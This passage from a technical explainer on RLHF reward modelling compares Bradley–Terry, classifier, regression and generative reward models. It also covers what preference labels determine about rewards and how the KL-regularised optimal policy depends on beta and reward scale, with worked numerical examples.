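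In the example with A, B and C, A won 80.5% of its comparisons, B won 50% and C won 19.5%. The log-odds of these win rates are 1.42, 0 and −1.42. The classifier therefore gives the same order as Bradley–Terry, but neighbouring scores differ by 1.42 instead of 1.00. Its scores also depend on which responses each one was compared with, since a mediocre response wins often against bad ones.

Sun and colleagues compared the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental runs, covering six language models, two datasets, six levels of label noise, and different amounts of data and ways of choosing pairs. They concluded that classifiers were an effective alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss. This is good evidence that Bradley–Terry is unnecessary for choosing the best of several candidate responses, where only the order matters. It is weaker evidence for policy training, which balances reward differences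 against a KL penalty, so changing the size of those differences changes the result even if the order stays the same.

Another alternative is regression, in which annotators rate each response and the model learns to predict the rating. Comparing the two methods fairly is difficult because they need different kinds of labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) therefore collected both kinds for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After removing pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, the team had 7,118 comparisons.

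They trained every version from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which the reward model should score the better one higher. RewardBench scores are averages over four categories, including safety and reasoning.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with a required margin | 91.5 |
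| Bradley–Terry, loss scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

The margin version subtracts 1, 2 or 3 from the reward difference inside σ, so a stronger preference needs a larger difference to reach the same loss. Meta used a margin for Llama 2, but Lambert notes that Meta dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. The scaled version instead multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, as if the annotator had given the same label that many times.

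Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between regression and Bradley–Terry matters little as long as training uses the strength of each preference. The scores fit that conclusion, and combining the methods and further adjusting the model's parameters raised the best score to 94.1. But the differences are small and come from one dataset and one test.

The training data seem to matter more than the loss. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports on two generations of Bradley–Terry reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The older one averaged 70.1% across seven tests, and the new one, trained on preference data that people and AI systems had curated together, averaged 85.8%. A further version averaged 88.6%, with 97.8% on RewardBench and 86.5% on the harder RewardBench 2, where most questions require picking the best of four responses. No change of loss in the HelpSteer2-Preference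 experiments had nearly as large an effect.

### Reward models that write out a judgement

Some developers have replaced the scalar head with a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before giving its verdict. NVIDIA's original Nemotron-Cascade used a scalar Bradley–Terry model, while *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), published the same month, describes a generative one with 235 billion parameters. That model discusses the strengths and weaknesses of two candidate responses to a conversation, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. NVIDIA's team chose it because, in their reading of recent research, generative reward models generalise better and are harder for a policy to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also uses one.

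Written judgements take more computation than scalar scores. The HelpSteer2-Preference team estimated that a scalar model needs about as much computation as writing one token, while a written comparison can take hundreds of tokens. Nemotron-Cascade 2's developers compared every pair of responses to a prompt, which would mean 120 written judgements for 16 responses. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA compared each response with one fixed response from another model and penalised the reward model for reasoning at length. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), Shopee's developers also used a reference answer where they had one. Their system gives a reward of 1 if the policy's response is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse, which discards information about how much better the response is.

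The training objective often changes as well. Developers commonly train generative reward models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever the verdict matches the annotator's label. As Lambert points out, this maximises the average probability of a correct verdict rather than the average log-probability. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, maximum likelihood leads the model to predict A with probability 0.73, whereas a model rewarded for matching labels does best by always answering A. Its verdicts then no longer show how divided the annotators were, so developers cannot convert them into a reward difference.

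*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) keeps the original likelihood by treating the written reasoning as an unobserved step and averaging over the reasoning the model might produce. The resulting gradient again weights each pair by the probability the model gives to the wrong preference.

A model rewarded only for its verdict can also get a two-way choice right for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same responses. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. An AI system judged how well the critiques matched, so these figures are approximate. When the team also rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for making the same main points as the human critics, its accuracy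 on RewardBench 2 rose from 54.4% to 57.6%.

Their tests also compare generative and scalar models on labels held out from training.

| Model | Output | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025), prompted to judge | Written | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Alibaba's model, 32 billion parameters | Written | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | Number | 80.7% | 71.8% |
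| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8 billion parameters | Number | 79.1% | 68.7% |

These seven tests differ from the seven in the Skywork report, so the averages are not comparable. Alibaba's team found that scalar models were better at small sizes, while generative models gained more from additional parameters. The models also had different training data, so it is hard to attribute the difference to output type alone.

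Which type of model scores higher can depend on the test. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes DeepSeek's results for two 27-billion-parameter models, one Bradley–Terry and one generative. The Bradley–Terry model scored higher on one test of human preferences (68.3% to 64.7%), and the generative model scored higher on another benchmark (69.0% to 57.9%). Without RewardBench, which the paper's team considered contaminated by training data, the two models averaged 64.3% and 64.5%. In November 2026, Lambert thought that generative models still tended to trail existing reward models on such tests, which is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's reasons for switching.

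A more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Some reasoned before answering, and others gave only a verdict. A larger model, which agreed with Reddit users' votes on stories 79% of the time, supplied the training labels and later judged the policies. At every size, the reasoning judges matched its labels more often than the verdict-only judges did. But the verdict-only judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961, while the one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and later fell to 501.

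The loss may be part of the reason. Raychev and colleagues trained the verdict-only judges by maximum likelihood, raising the log-probability of the correct label, and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning on whether the verdict was correct. The experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the objective. The model that judged the policies was also a verdict-only model, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

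## What the labels determine about the reward

Suppose annotators choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes, and developers have unlimited labels on every pair of responses. Maximum likelihood then recovers the difference in latent reward between any two responses to the same prompt. It does not recover the rewards themselves, and even the differences depend on what developers assume about the noise in annotators' choices.

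### The fit with unlimited labels

Take a pair in which annotators prefer the first response with probability p, and let q be the probability that the reward model gives to that choice. Over many labels, the average loss on this pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The first term, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is the entropy of the label, which measures how unpredictable the annotator's choice is. The second is the KL divergence of the true choice probabilities from the predicted ones. Training does not change the entropy, so the loss is lowest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when q = p.

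If the true reward difference is 1, then p is 0.73 and the entropy is 0.58. A model with a reward difference of 0 has an average loss of 0.69, and a model with a difference of 2 has an average loss of 0.66. Only a difference of 1 gives a loss of 0.58, because the logistic function gives a different probability for each reward difference.

The true reward function makes the divergence zero for every pair, so it minimises the loss over the whole dataset. Annotators don't need to compare every pair, because reward differences add up along a chain of comparisons.

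The fit approaches this ideal gradually as the number of labels grows. Zhu and colleagues bound the error for a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. With n labels, the bound is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many labels. But the bound covers only the ways in which the compared responses differ. If both responses in every pair are in English, the labels contain no information about how much annotators value an answer in French.

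### A constant for each prompt

Adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves their differences unchanged. If r(x, y) fits the labels, so does r(x, y) + c(x) for any function c of the prompt x.

Suppose two poems written for the same prompt have rewards of 2 and 1, and so do two answers to a tax question. Adding 10 to the rewards of both poems gives 12 and 11, but annotators still prefer the better poem with probability 0.73. The labels therefore cannot determine whether the poems are better than, worse than or as good as the tax answers.

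A trained reward model will still score both the poems and the tax answers, but how those scores compare depends on the network's starting parameters, any regularisation and how it generalises between prompts. A developer who compares a policy's average scores on poetry and tax to find its weak areas may therefore be measuring the effects of these factors instead of the policy's performance. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, the calibration of its probabilities and the behaviour it leads to, instead of treating its raw score as an absolute value.

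Researchers can remove the ambiguity by convention. Zhu and colleagues, for example, require the feature weights to sum to zero. This picks one of the many reward functions that fit the labels equally well, but adds no information about the annotator.

Comparisons between responses to different prompts would add information. For example, an annotator could judge whether a poem is a better response to its prompt than a tax answer is to its own. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to such comparisons. If a chain of them connected all the prompts, only one constant would remain undetermined for the whole dataset. But people may find these comparisons hard to make, and standard RLHF data doesn't include them.

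### The unit of reward

Multiplying every reward by 2 changes the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the labels determine the scale of the reward, but only because the model assumes a particular amount of noise.

The plain Bradley–Terry model, fitted to one annotator's labels, recovers the reward difference divided by the scale of the annotator's noise. The labels alone don't determine either quantity separately. Suppose two annotators both value one response exactly 1 more than another. The first has the standard amount of noise and prefers the better response 73% of the time. The second has half as much noise and prefers it 88% of the time. Fitted separately to their labels, the model gives a reward difference of 1 for the first and 2 for the second.

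Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that preference labels don't uniquely determine the rewards in Thurstone's model when each response has its own noise level. For example, doubling every reward and every noise level leaves all the choice probabilities the same.

When the noise varies between comparisons, the unit of reward varies too. A fitted difference of 0.5 might mean that the two responses are almost equally good, or that one is much better but hard to judge. Disagreement between annotators has the same effect. Fang and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model can represent it only by shrinking the reward difference.

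One proposal is to add two yes-or-no labels for each response, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. The distance between the bars then sets the unit of reward. For example, suppose the bars are at rewards of 0 and 1 and the noise is normal. If a response clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time, its average reward must be 1 and its noise must have a standard deviation of 1. If it clears the low bar only 69% of the time and the high bar still 50%, the average is again 1, but the standard deviation is 2.

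Training with these extra labels improved reward models and policies on four datasets where annotators often disagreed. But Fang and colleagues created the labels by setting cut-offs on scores from other reward models or judges. They didn't ask annotators about the two bars, so it is unknown whether people would apply the bars consistently.

### The spacing between rewards

The link function is also an assumption, and changing it changes the spacing between rewards. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C 99.3% of the time. The table gives the rewards inferred from these percentages under three link functions. The normal curve is Thurstone's, with the noise in the difference scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The straight line sets the probability to 0.5 plus the reward difference, limited to between 0 and 1.

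| Link function | A minus B | B minus C | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.0 |
| Normal curve | 0.62 | 2.47 | 4.0 |
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.49 | 2.1 |

All three rank A above B and B above C, and all three match the observed frequencies exactly. They differ in how large the gap between B and C is relative to the gap between A and B. Changing the unit cannot remove this difference, because it multiplies both gaps by the same number.

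Comparing A with C directly would help to decide between the three links. In 10,000 comparisons, annotators should choose C about 25 times if the logistic link is correct, 10 times if the normal curve is, and never if the straight line is. So the data can in principle be used to identify the link, but a few random answers could hide the difference. If annotators answered at random 1% of the time, that would add about 50 choices of C.

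*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) gives conditions under which the spacing is identifiable even when the link is unknown. Suppose two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities under different links. Then some increasing function m converts the reward differences of one into those of the other. Under both reward functions, the difference from A to C is the sum of the differences from A to B and from B to C, so m must satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation multiply their input by a constant. The two reward functions therefore have the same spacing and differ at most in their unit and their prompt constants.

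The argument requires sets of three responses to the same prompt in which any two could be compared. These sets must cover the whole range of reward differences, and the same link must apply to every prompt. Unlimited data from randomly sampled response pairs would include the necessary comparisons. A real dataset with one pair per prompt never compares all three pairs in a set, so any information about the link has to come from the network treating responses to different prompts as similar. In practice, developers who use the logistic link are mostly assuming the spacing between rewards, and Kallus notes that a wrong link can bias the inferred rewards.

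### The reward as the logarithm of a distribution

If the logistic link is correct, the fitted rewards also define a probability distribution. For example, exponentiating rewards of 2, 1 and 0 gives weights of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a constant to all three rewards does not change these probabilities. Dumoulin and colleagues attribute this implicit preference distribution, written here as p*, to the annotator.

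Their first theorem is that if annotators follow Luce's rule with distribution p*, the expected loss is lowest when e^(r(y)) is proportional to p*(y) for every response y. The best fit matches every choice probability, so r(y₁) − r(y₂) must equal log p*(y₁) − log p*(y₂) for any two responses. Then r(y) − log p*(y) is the same for every response, which means the reward is log p* plus a constant.

The theorem requires full support, meaning that every pair of responses has some chance of being compared. For a finite set of responses, a chain of comparisons is enough, but some connection between the responses is essential.

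The theorem explains why a small network could recover the distribution from 32,768 pairs in Dumoulin and colleagues' simulation. Each "response" was a number between −10 and 10, and the pairs were drawn uniformly at random. The implicit distribution had a narrow peak at −2.5 containing 40% of the probability and a wider one at 2.5 containing the other 60%. The network had four hidden layers of 64 units, and its output closely matched the logarithm of this distribution apart from a constant offset.

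Uniform sampling satisfied the full-support condition, because any two numbers could be compared. If the simulated annotator had compared only numbers of the same sign, the network could have learned the shape of each peak but not the 40–60 split between them, because the reward on each side would have had its own free constant, as the reward for each prompt does in RLHF.

The experiment tests the theorem under favourable conditions, with one dimension and plenty of data. The same number of pairs would cover only a tiny fraction of possible sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues therefore say it is still unclear why preference data steers language models as well as it does. They suggest that natural sentences may make up a small part of the possible ones, or that training can push a model in the right direction without recovering the whole distribution.

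The theorem holds for whatever distribution p* the choices imply, but that distribution need not resemble what the annotator would write or want to read most often. Another experiment used a simulated annotator built from a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under Luce's rule, this annotator preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more about 97% of the time. A language model multiplies a probability for each token, so any particular long sentence has a very low probability, even if the model nearly always writes long ones. Real preference datasets, by contrast, tend to show a slight preference for longer responses.

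### Rewards spread over several steps

In robotics and games, annotators compare sequences of actions, and the reward model scores each step. The usual model of their choices applies the logistic function to the difference in return, the total reward over a sequence, to get the probability that an annotator prefers one sequence to the other. Later rewards usually count for less, because their weight is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step. Some researchers instead assume that people judge regret, which is how far the actions fall short of the best available.

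Many different step rewards give the same returns, so comparisons can leave more undetermined about step rewards than about the reward for a single response. Potential shaping is one way to construct such step rewards. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s, with Φ(s) = 0 for states that end the task. It then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

For example, suppose a robot can reach its goal directly or through a midpoint. Here γ is 0.9, and the potentials of the start, midpoint and goal are 3, 10 and 0.

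| Step or route | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to midpoint | 0 | 6 |
| Midpoint to goal | 10 | 0 |
| Start to goal directly | 5 | 2 |
| Return through the midpoint | 9 | 6 |
| Return by the direct route | 5 | 2 |

The shaped reward function rewards reaching the midpoint instead of the goal. The longer route's return is still higher by 4, so annotators prefer it with the same probability, 0.98. In the sum of the changes in potential along a route, each intermediate potential cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the starting potential remains, and it lowers both returns by 3.

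*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly how far noisy comparisons determine the reward, given unlimited data and a known noise level. If annotators compare complete sequences from the start of the task, the labels determine the reward up to potential shaping in which all starting states have the same potential, and any change to the reward for steps that the system can never reach. If annotators compare only sequences with the same starting state, each starting state can have its own potential, which is the counterpart of the prompt constant.

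Comparing fragments from the middle of sequences removes much of the ambiguity. In the example, the original reward is 10 for the step from midpoint to goal and 0 for the step from start to midpoint. The shaped reward is 0 for the first of these steps and 6 for the second, so one comparison between them would distinguish the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible step exactly.

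That result relies on an unusual comparison between a single step and an empty fragment, whose return is zero. Annotators who compare short video clips have no such zero point. If every clip has the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for each step changes every return equally, so the labels can't determine the constant. It could still matter later if the policy can affect how long an episode lasts, since a positive constant favors longer episodes.

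A language model produces its response one token at a time. Labels on complete responses constrain each response's total reward relative to the others, but they do not determine how much of that total to assign to each token.

### Reading strength from inconsistency

Annotators' mistakes show how far apart the rewards are, so an annotator who never made mistakes would reveal less about the reward than one who did. Without noise, giving responses A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0 leads to the same choices as giving them 100, 1 and 0, because A always beats B and B always beats C. With Bradley–Terry noise, annotators choose B over A 27% of the time under the first set of rewards and practically never under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sequences of actions, where noisy comparisons of fragments reveal the size of differences and noiseless ones reveal only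 the order of the fragments.

When outcomes are uncertain, the order of the rewards is not enough to determine the best choice. For example, an annotator might choose between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If the rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the gamble averages 1 and is as good as B. If they are 100, 1 and 0, it averages 50 and is far better. Asking annotators to choose between gambles like these would reveal the spacing between rewards, up to a choice of unit and zero point, even if there were no noise in their answers. Economists have long defined strength of preference this way, but RLHF estimates it from how often people contradict themselves or each other.

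This inference depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Developers can therefore change the apparent strength of a preference without changing what anyone values. Suppose two annotators label every pair independently, each preferring the better response with probability 0.73, and the developers keep only the pairs on which they agree. The better response wins 0.73²/(0.73² + 0.27²) = 88% of the remaining pairs, so the fitted reward difference rises from 1 to 2. More careful instructions could have a similar effect by making annotators more consistent.

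Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that annotators' consistency is often a poor guide to how much a preference matters. Annotators can agree as closely about correcting a spelling mistake as about correcting dangerous health advice, so Bradley–Terry gives the two corrections almost the same reward difference. The reward difference is too small when people have strong but conflicting preferences, such as for hot or iced coffee, because their pooled choices look like indifference.

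Most datasets have only one label per pair, so even the size of the fitted difference in reward comes from how the network generalises across similar pairs.

To measure strength of preference directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected judgements on more than 25,000 pairs, and the annotators reported that the question added about 6–10% to the time per label. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with a mean squared error 56% lower than a model trained on ordinary preferences. This shows that the amounts contain consistent information that the ordinary fit misses. It doesn't establish that they are the right measure of value, because the models were tested on predicting the same kind of answer and no one actually paid.

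Whitfill and Slocum also found that the amounts were more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution, which they take as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This argument is weaker, because the logistic distribution in the model describes only the noise in a single comparison, whereas the amounts across thousands of pairs also reflect real differences in quality.

Response time is another possible signal, because people often answer faster when their preference is strong. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of response times within a group, such as one annotator's labels, so that a generally slow annotator doesn't appear to have weak preferences. In simulations, where the response times were also simulated, the method needed 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The experiments with language models used agreement between annotators as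 the signal instead of response time.

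## How the fitted reward trains the policy

The reward model scores each response to a prompt, and policy training uses those scores to set the probability that the policy produces each response. The simplest training goal is to maximize the average score. A policy that achieves this always produces each prompt's top-scoring response, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses, one preferred by annotators 51% of the time and the other 49%. A policy that maximizes the average score would always produce the first.

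RLHF therefore subtracts the KL penalty from the average score and maximises

J(π) = E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where both terms are averages over the training prompts. The penalty on a single response is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). If training has made a response twice as likely as it was under the reference policy, the penalty on that response is 0.69β.

### The optimal policy

For one prompt, with x left out of the notation, the objective is the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. To find its maximum, define a new distribution

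π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore unique, and for each prompt

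π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r_φ(x, y)/β).

Suppose the fitted rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy produces each a third of the time.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.32 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | almost 0 | 2.00 | 1.10 |

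At β = 1, the optimal policy π* has an objective value of 1.31. Always producing A would raise the average reward to 2, but the divergence from the reference policy would be 1.10, so the objective value would be only 0.90, below the 1.00 from leaving the reference policy unchanged. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the general rule that a policy's shortfall from the best value equals β times its divergence from π*.

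The optimal policy depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. If the reference policy produced A and B 10% of the time each and C 80%, the optimum at β = 1 would be 0.41, 0.15 and 0.44, so C, the worst response, would still be the most common. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that this kind of training only reweights responses the reference policy can already produce. This is a weak restriction for language models, which give nearly every string some probability. If one response is a billion times less likely than another under π_ref, the two are equally likely under π* when the rarer one's reward is 20.7β higher, which is only 2.1 at β = 0.1.

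### Sampling, scoring and updating

Developers can't compute π* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. They use a policy-gradient method instead, which improves the policy using samples of its own responses. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
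2. The reward model scores each complete response.
3. The training software computes each response's log-probability under π and under π_ref, multiplies the difference by β and subtracts the result from the score. This gives a penalised reward.
4. The optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with high penalised rewards more likely and those with low ones less likely.

The next round uses fresh responses from the updated policy. The update follows the gradient of the objective, which Dumoulin and colleagues write as

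E[(r_φ(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) ∇log π(y|x)].

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇log π(y|x) makes response y more likely, and the penalised reward multiplying this gradient sets the size of the change. The formula uses the penalised reward only as a number for each sampled response, so the method works even when the reward is not differentiable with respect to the text.

In the example with β = 1, the policy starts at the reference, where the penalty is zero and the penalised rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Their average is 1, so the first update makes A more likely and C less likely. Suppose later updates overshoot and the probabilities become 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The penalised rewards are then 1.01, 2.43 and 2.81. A's penalised reward is now below the policy's average of 1.16, so the next update makes A less likely. At the optimum, all three penalised rewards equal 1.31 and the updates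 average zero. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula for π* from this condition by setting the derivative of the objective to zero while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, adds a value function and clipping to this loop. The value function is a second network that predicts the reward, and PPO updates the policy according to how far the actual result is above or below the prediction. Liu and colleagues explain that this reduces the variance of the gradient estimates. Clipping uses the ratio of an output's current probability under the policy to its probability when it was generated. Once this ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the same direction brings no gain. Clipping limits how much the policy changes in one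 round, while the KL penalty limits its total change from π_ref over all of training.

In practice, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over its tokens. The token penalties add up to the penalty on the whole response, so spreading the penalty out doesn't change the optimum.

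Real training only approximates π*. Xiao and colleagues state that the formula assumes the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. Neither assumption holds exactly for a neural network trained for a limited number of steps.

There is some evidence that training behaves roughly as the formula suggests. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) cite Anthropic's finding that average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training, and say that their theory does not yet explain it. The optimal policy follows the same relationship if the rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s. Its average reward is then s²/β above the reference policy's and its divergence is s²/(2β²), so the gain is s times the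 square root of twice the divergence. But this compares optimal policies at different values of β, whereas Anthropic's result describes policies at successive stages of training.

### Constants, scale and spacing

The constant c(x) that the labels leave undetermined for each prompt does not affect the optimal policy. Adding it to the rewards multiplies every weight in the formula for π* by e^(c(x)/β), and this factor cancels when the weights are normalised. For example, rewards of 12, 11 and 10 for three responses to a prompt give the same optimal policy as rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

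The constant can still make training noisier. Suppose the policy has one adjustable log-weight for each response, and the optimiser estimates the first update from a single sample without a value function. Before scaling by the learning rate, the expected change to A's log-weight is 0.33 whatever the constant. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.72 with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but 5.4 with rewards of 12, 11 and 10. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, it is 0.27. Xiao and colleagues note that subtracting the reference policy's average reward on each prompt helps to stabilise training but takes a lot of computation, so developers may subtract one average for all prompts instead.

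Other training objectives can be sensitive to the constant. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the policy learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Adding 10 to each reward would change the probabilities to 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30. This method needs a reward with a meaningful zero, which preference labels do not provide.

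Multiplying the rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, because the optimal policy depends on r and β only through r/β. Doubling the rewards from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 at β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, as does halving β with the original rewards. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, which can differ between reward models. For example, if developers discard pairs on which annotators disagree, and this doubles the fitted reward differences, the policy can move further from the reference at the same β.

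Practitioners can correct for a change in the reward's scale by adjusting β, provided the scale changed equally on every prompt. If annotators are more consistent on some prompts than on others, no single β will be right for all of them. The policy will concentrate more on the top response for prompts where annotators were consistent, even if they cared less about the choice there.

No choice of β can correct the relative spacing of the rewards. In the earlier comparison, the gap between B and C was 5.0 times the gap between A and B under the logistic link, 4.0 times under the normal curve and 2.1 times under the straight line. Suppose developers choose β in each case so that the policy produces A 2.7 times as often as B. With a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy then produces C 0.2%, 0.5% and 3% of the time, respectively.

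Developers can also deliberately change the spacing between rewards. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses that beat a reference response with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. If the reference response is already good, people would see little difference between the two, but at β = 1 the plain Bradley–Terry reward multiplies the second's probability relative to the first's by about ten. The paper proposes replacing the reward r with log σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the reward of the reference response. This is the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference response, and it reduces the factor to 1.01.

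With B as the reference response and β = 1, this transformation changes the optimal policy's probabilities for A, B and C from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. The ranking and the labels stay the same. In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed reward gave a better trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, as judged by other models.

### From log-odds to a quantity to maximise

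In the likelihood, a reward difference of 2 means that annotators prefer the higher-reward response 88% of the time. Policy training treats the same difference as an amount of benefit and averages rewards over responses and prompts. Before the penalty, always producing B has the same expected reward as producing A half the time and C the other half, since both average 1. The Bradley–Terry model does not imply that the annotator would be indifferent between these policies.

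Liu and colleagues explain that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the objective is equivalent to maximising the average log-odds that the policy's response beats one from the reference policy, minus the same penalty. This can differ sharply from maximising how often the policy wins. Suppose one policy wins 90% of comparisons on every prompt, while another wins 99.9% on half the prompts and 30% on the rest. The first has average log-odds of 2.2 and the second 3.0. Ignoring the penalty, the second scores higher on the objective, even though it wins only 65% of comparisons overall.

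Averaging rewards makes sense if the reward is a utility, meaning that people would choose between uncertain outcomes according to their average reward. Whitfill and Slocum explain that an improvement of 5 on one prompt must then be worth exactly as much as five improvements of 1 on others. The noise model must also be right, so that choice frequencies reveal these amounts.

A network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that improves one response can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while fitting a policy directly to preference labels, and the loss rose on 27% of them even as the average loss fell. In their example, a model that makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each wins on more prompts than one that corrects a single medical error worth 100. They prove that no algorithm given only the direction of each preference can always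 find the best model available.

Another justification does not treat the reward as a utility. If annotators follow Luce's rule with an implicit preference distribution p*, a correct fit makes e^r proportional to p*. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · p*(y|x)^(1/β).

Dumoulin and colleagues call the optimal policy a product of experts. A response is likely under this policy if both the reference policy and the annotator's distribution give it enough probability. On this reading, policy training combines the two distributions, and β sets the weight of the annotator's distribution.

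Korbak and colleagues give a related interpretation based on Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. At β = 1, the interpretation is exact if the reward is the log-probability that a response meets some standard, such as being inoffensive. A plain Bradley–Terry reward can't be a log-probability because it has no upper limit. The log σ transformation turns it into a reward that can.

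The product formula justifies the policy only if the product is the distribution developers want. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the optimum is p* itself, which is why the A, B and C example gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the reference policy already produces the responses in those proportions, it matches the annotators' distribution, but training at β = 1 moves it away by squaring the probabilities and normalising them, which gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

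### Reproducing preferences or maximising reward

Developers usually set β well below 1, which brings the policy much closer to maximising reward than to reproducing p*. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of 0.01 to 0.1, which raise preference probabilities to the 10th to 100th power. If 80% of people prefer one response and 20% the other, and the reference policy gives both equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces the first 99.9999% of the time. This assumes that developers use the fitted rewards without rescaling them and train the policy to the optimum, so actual policies may be less extreme.

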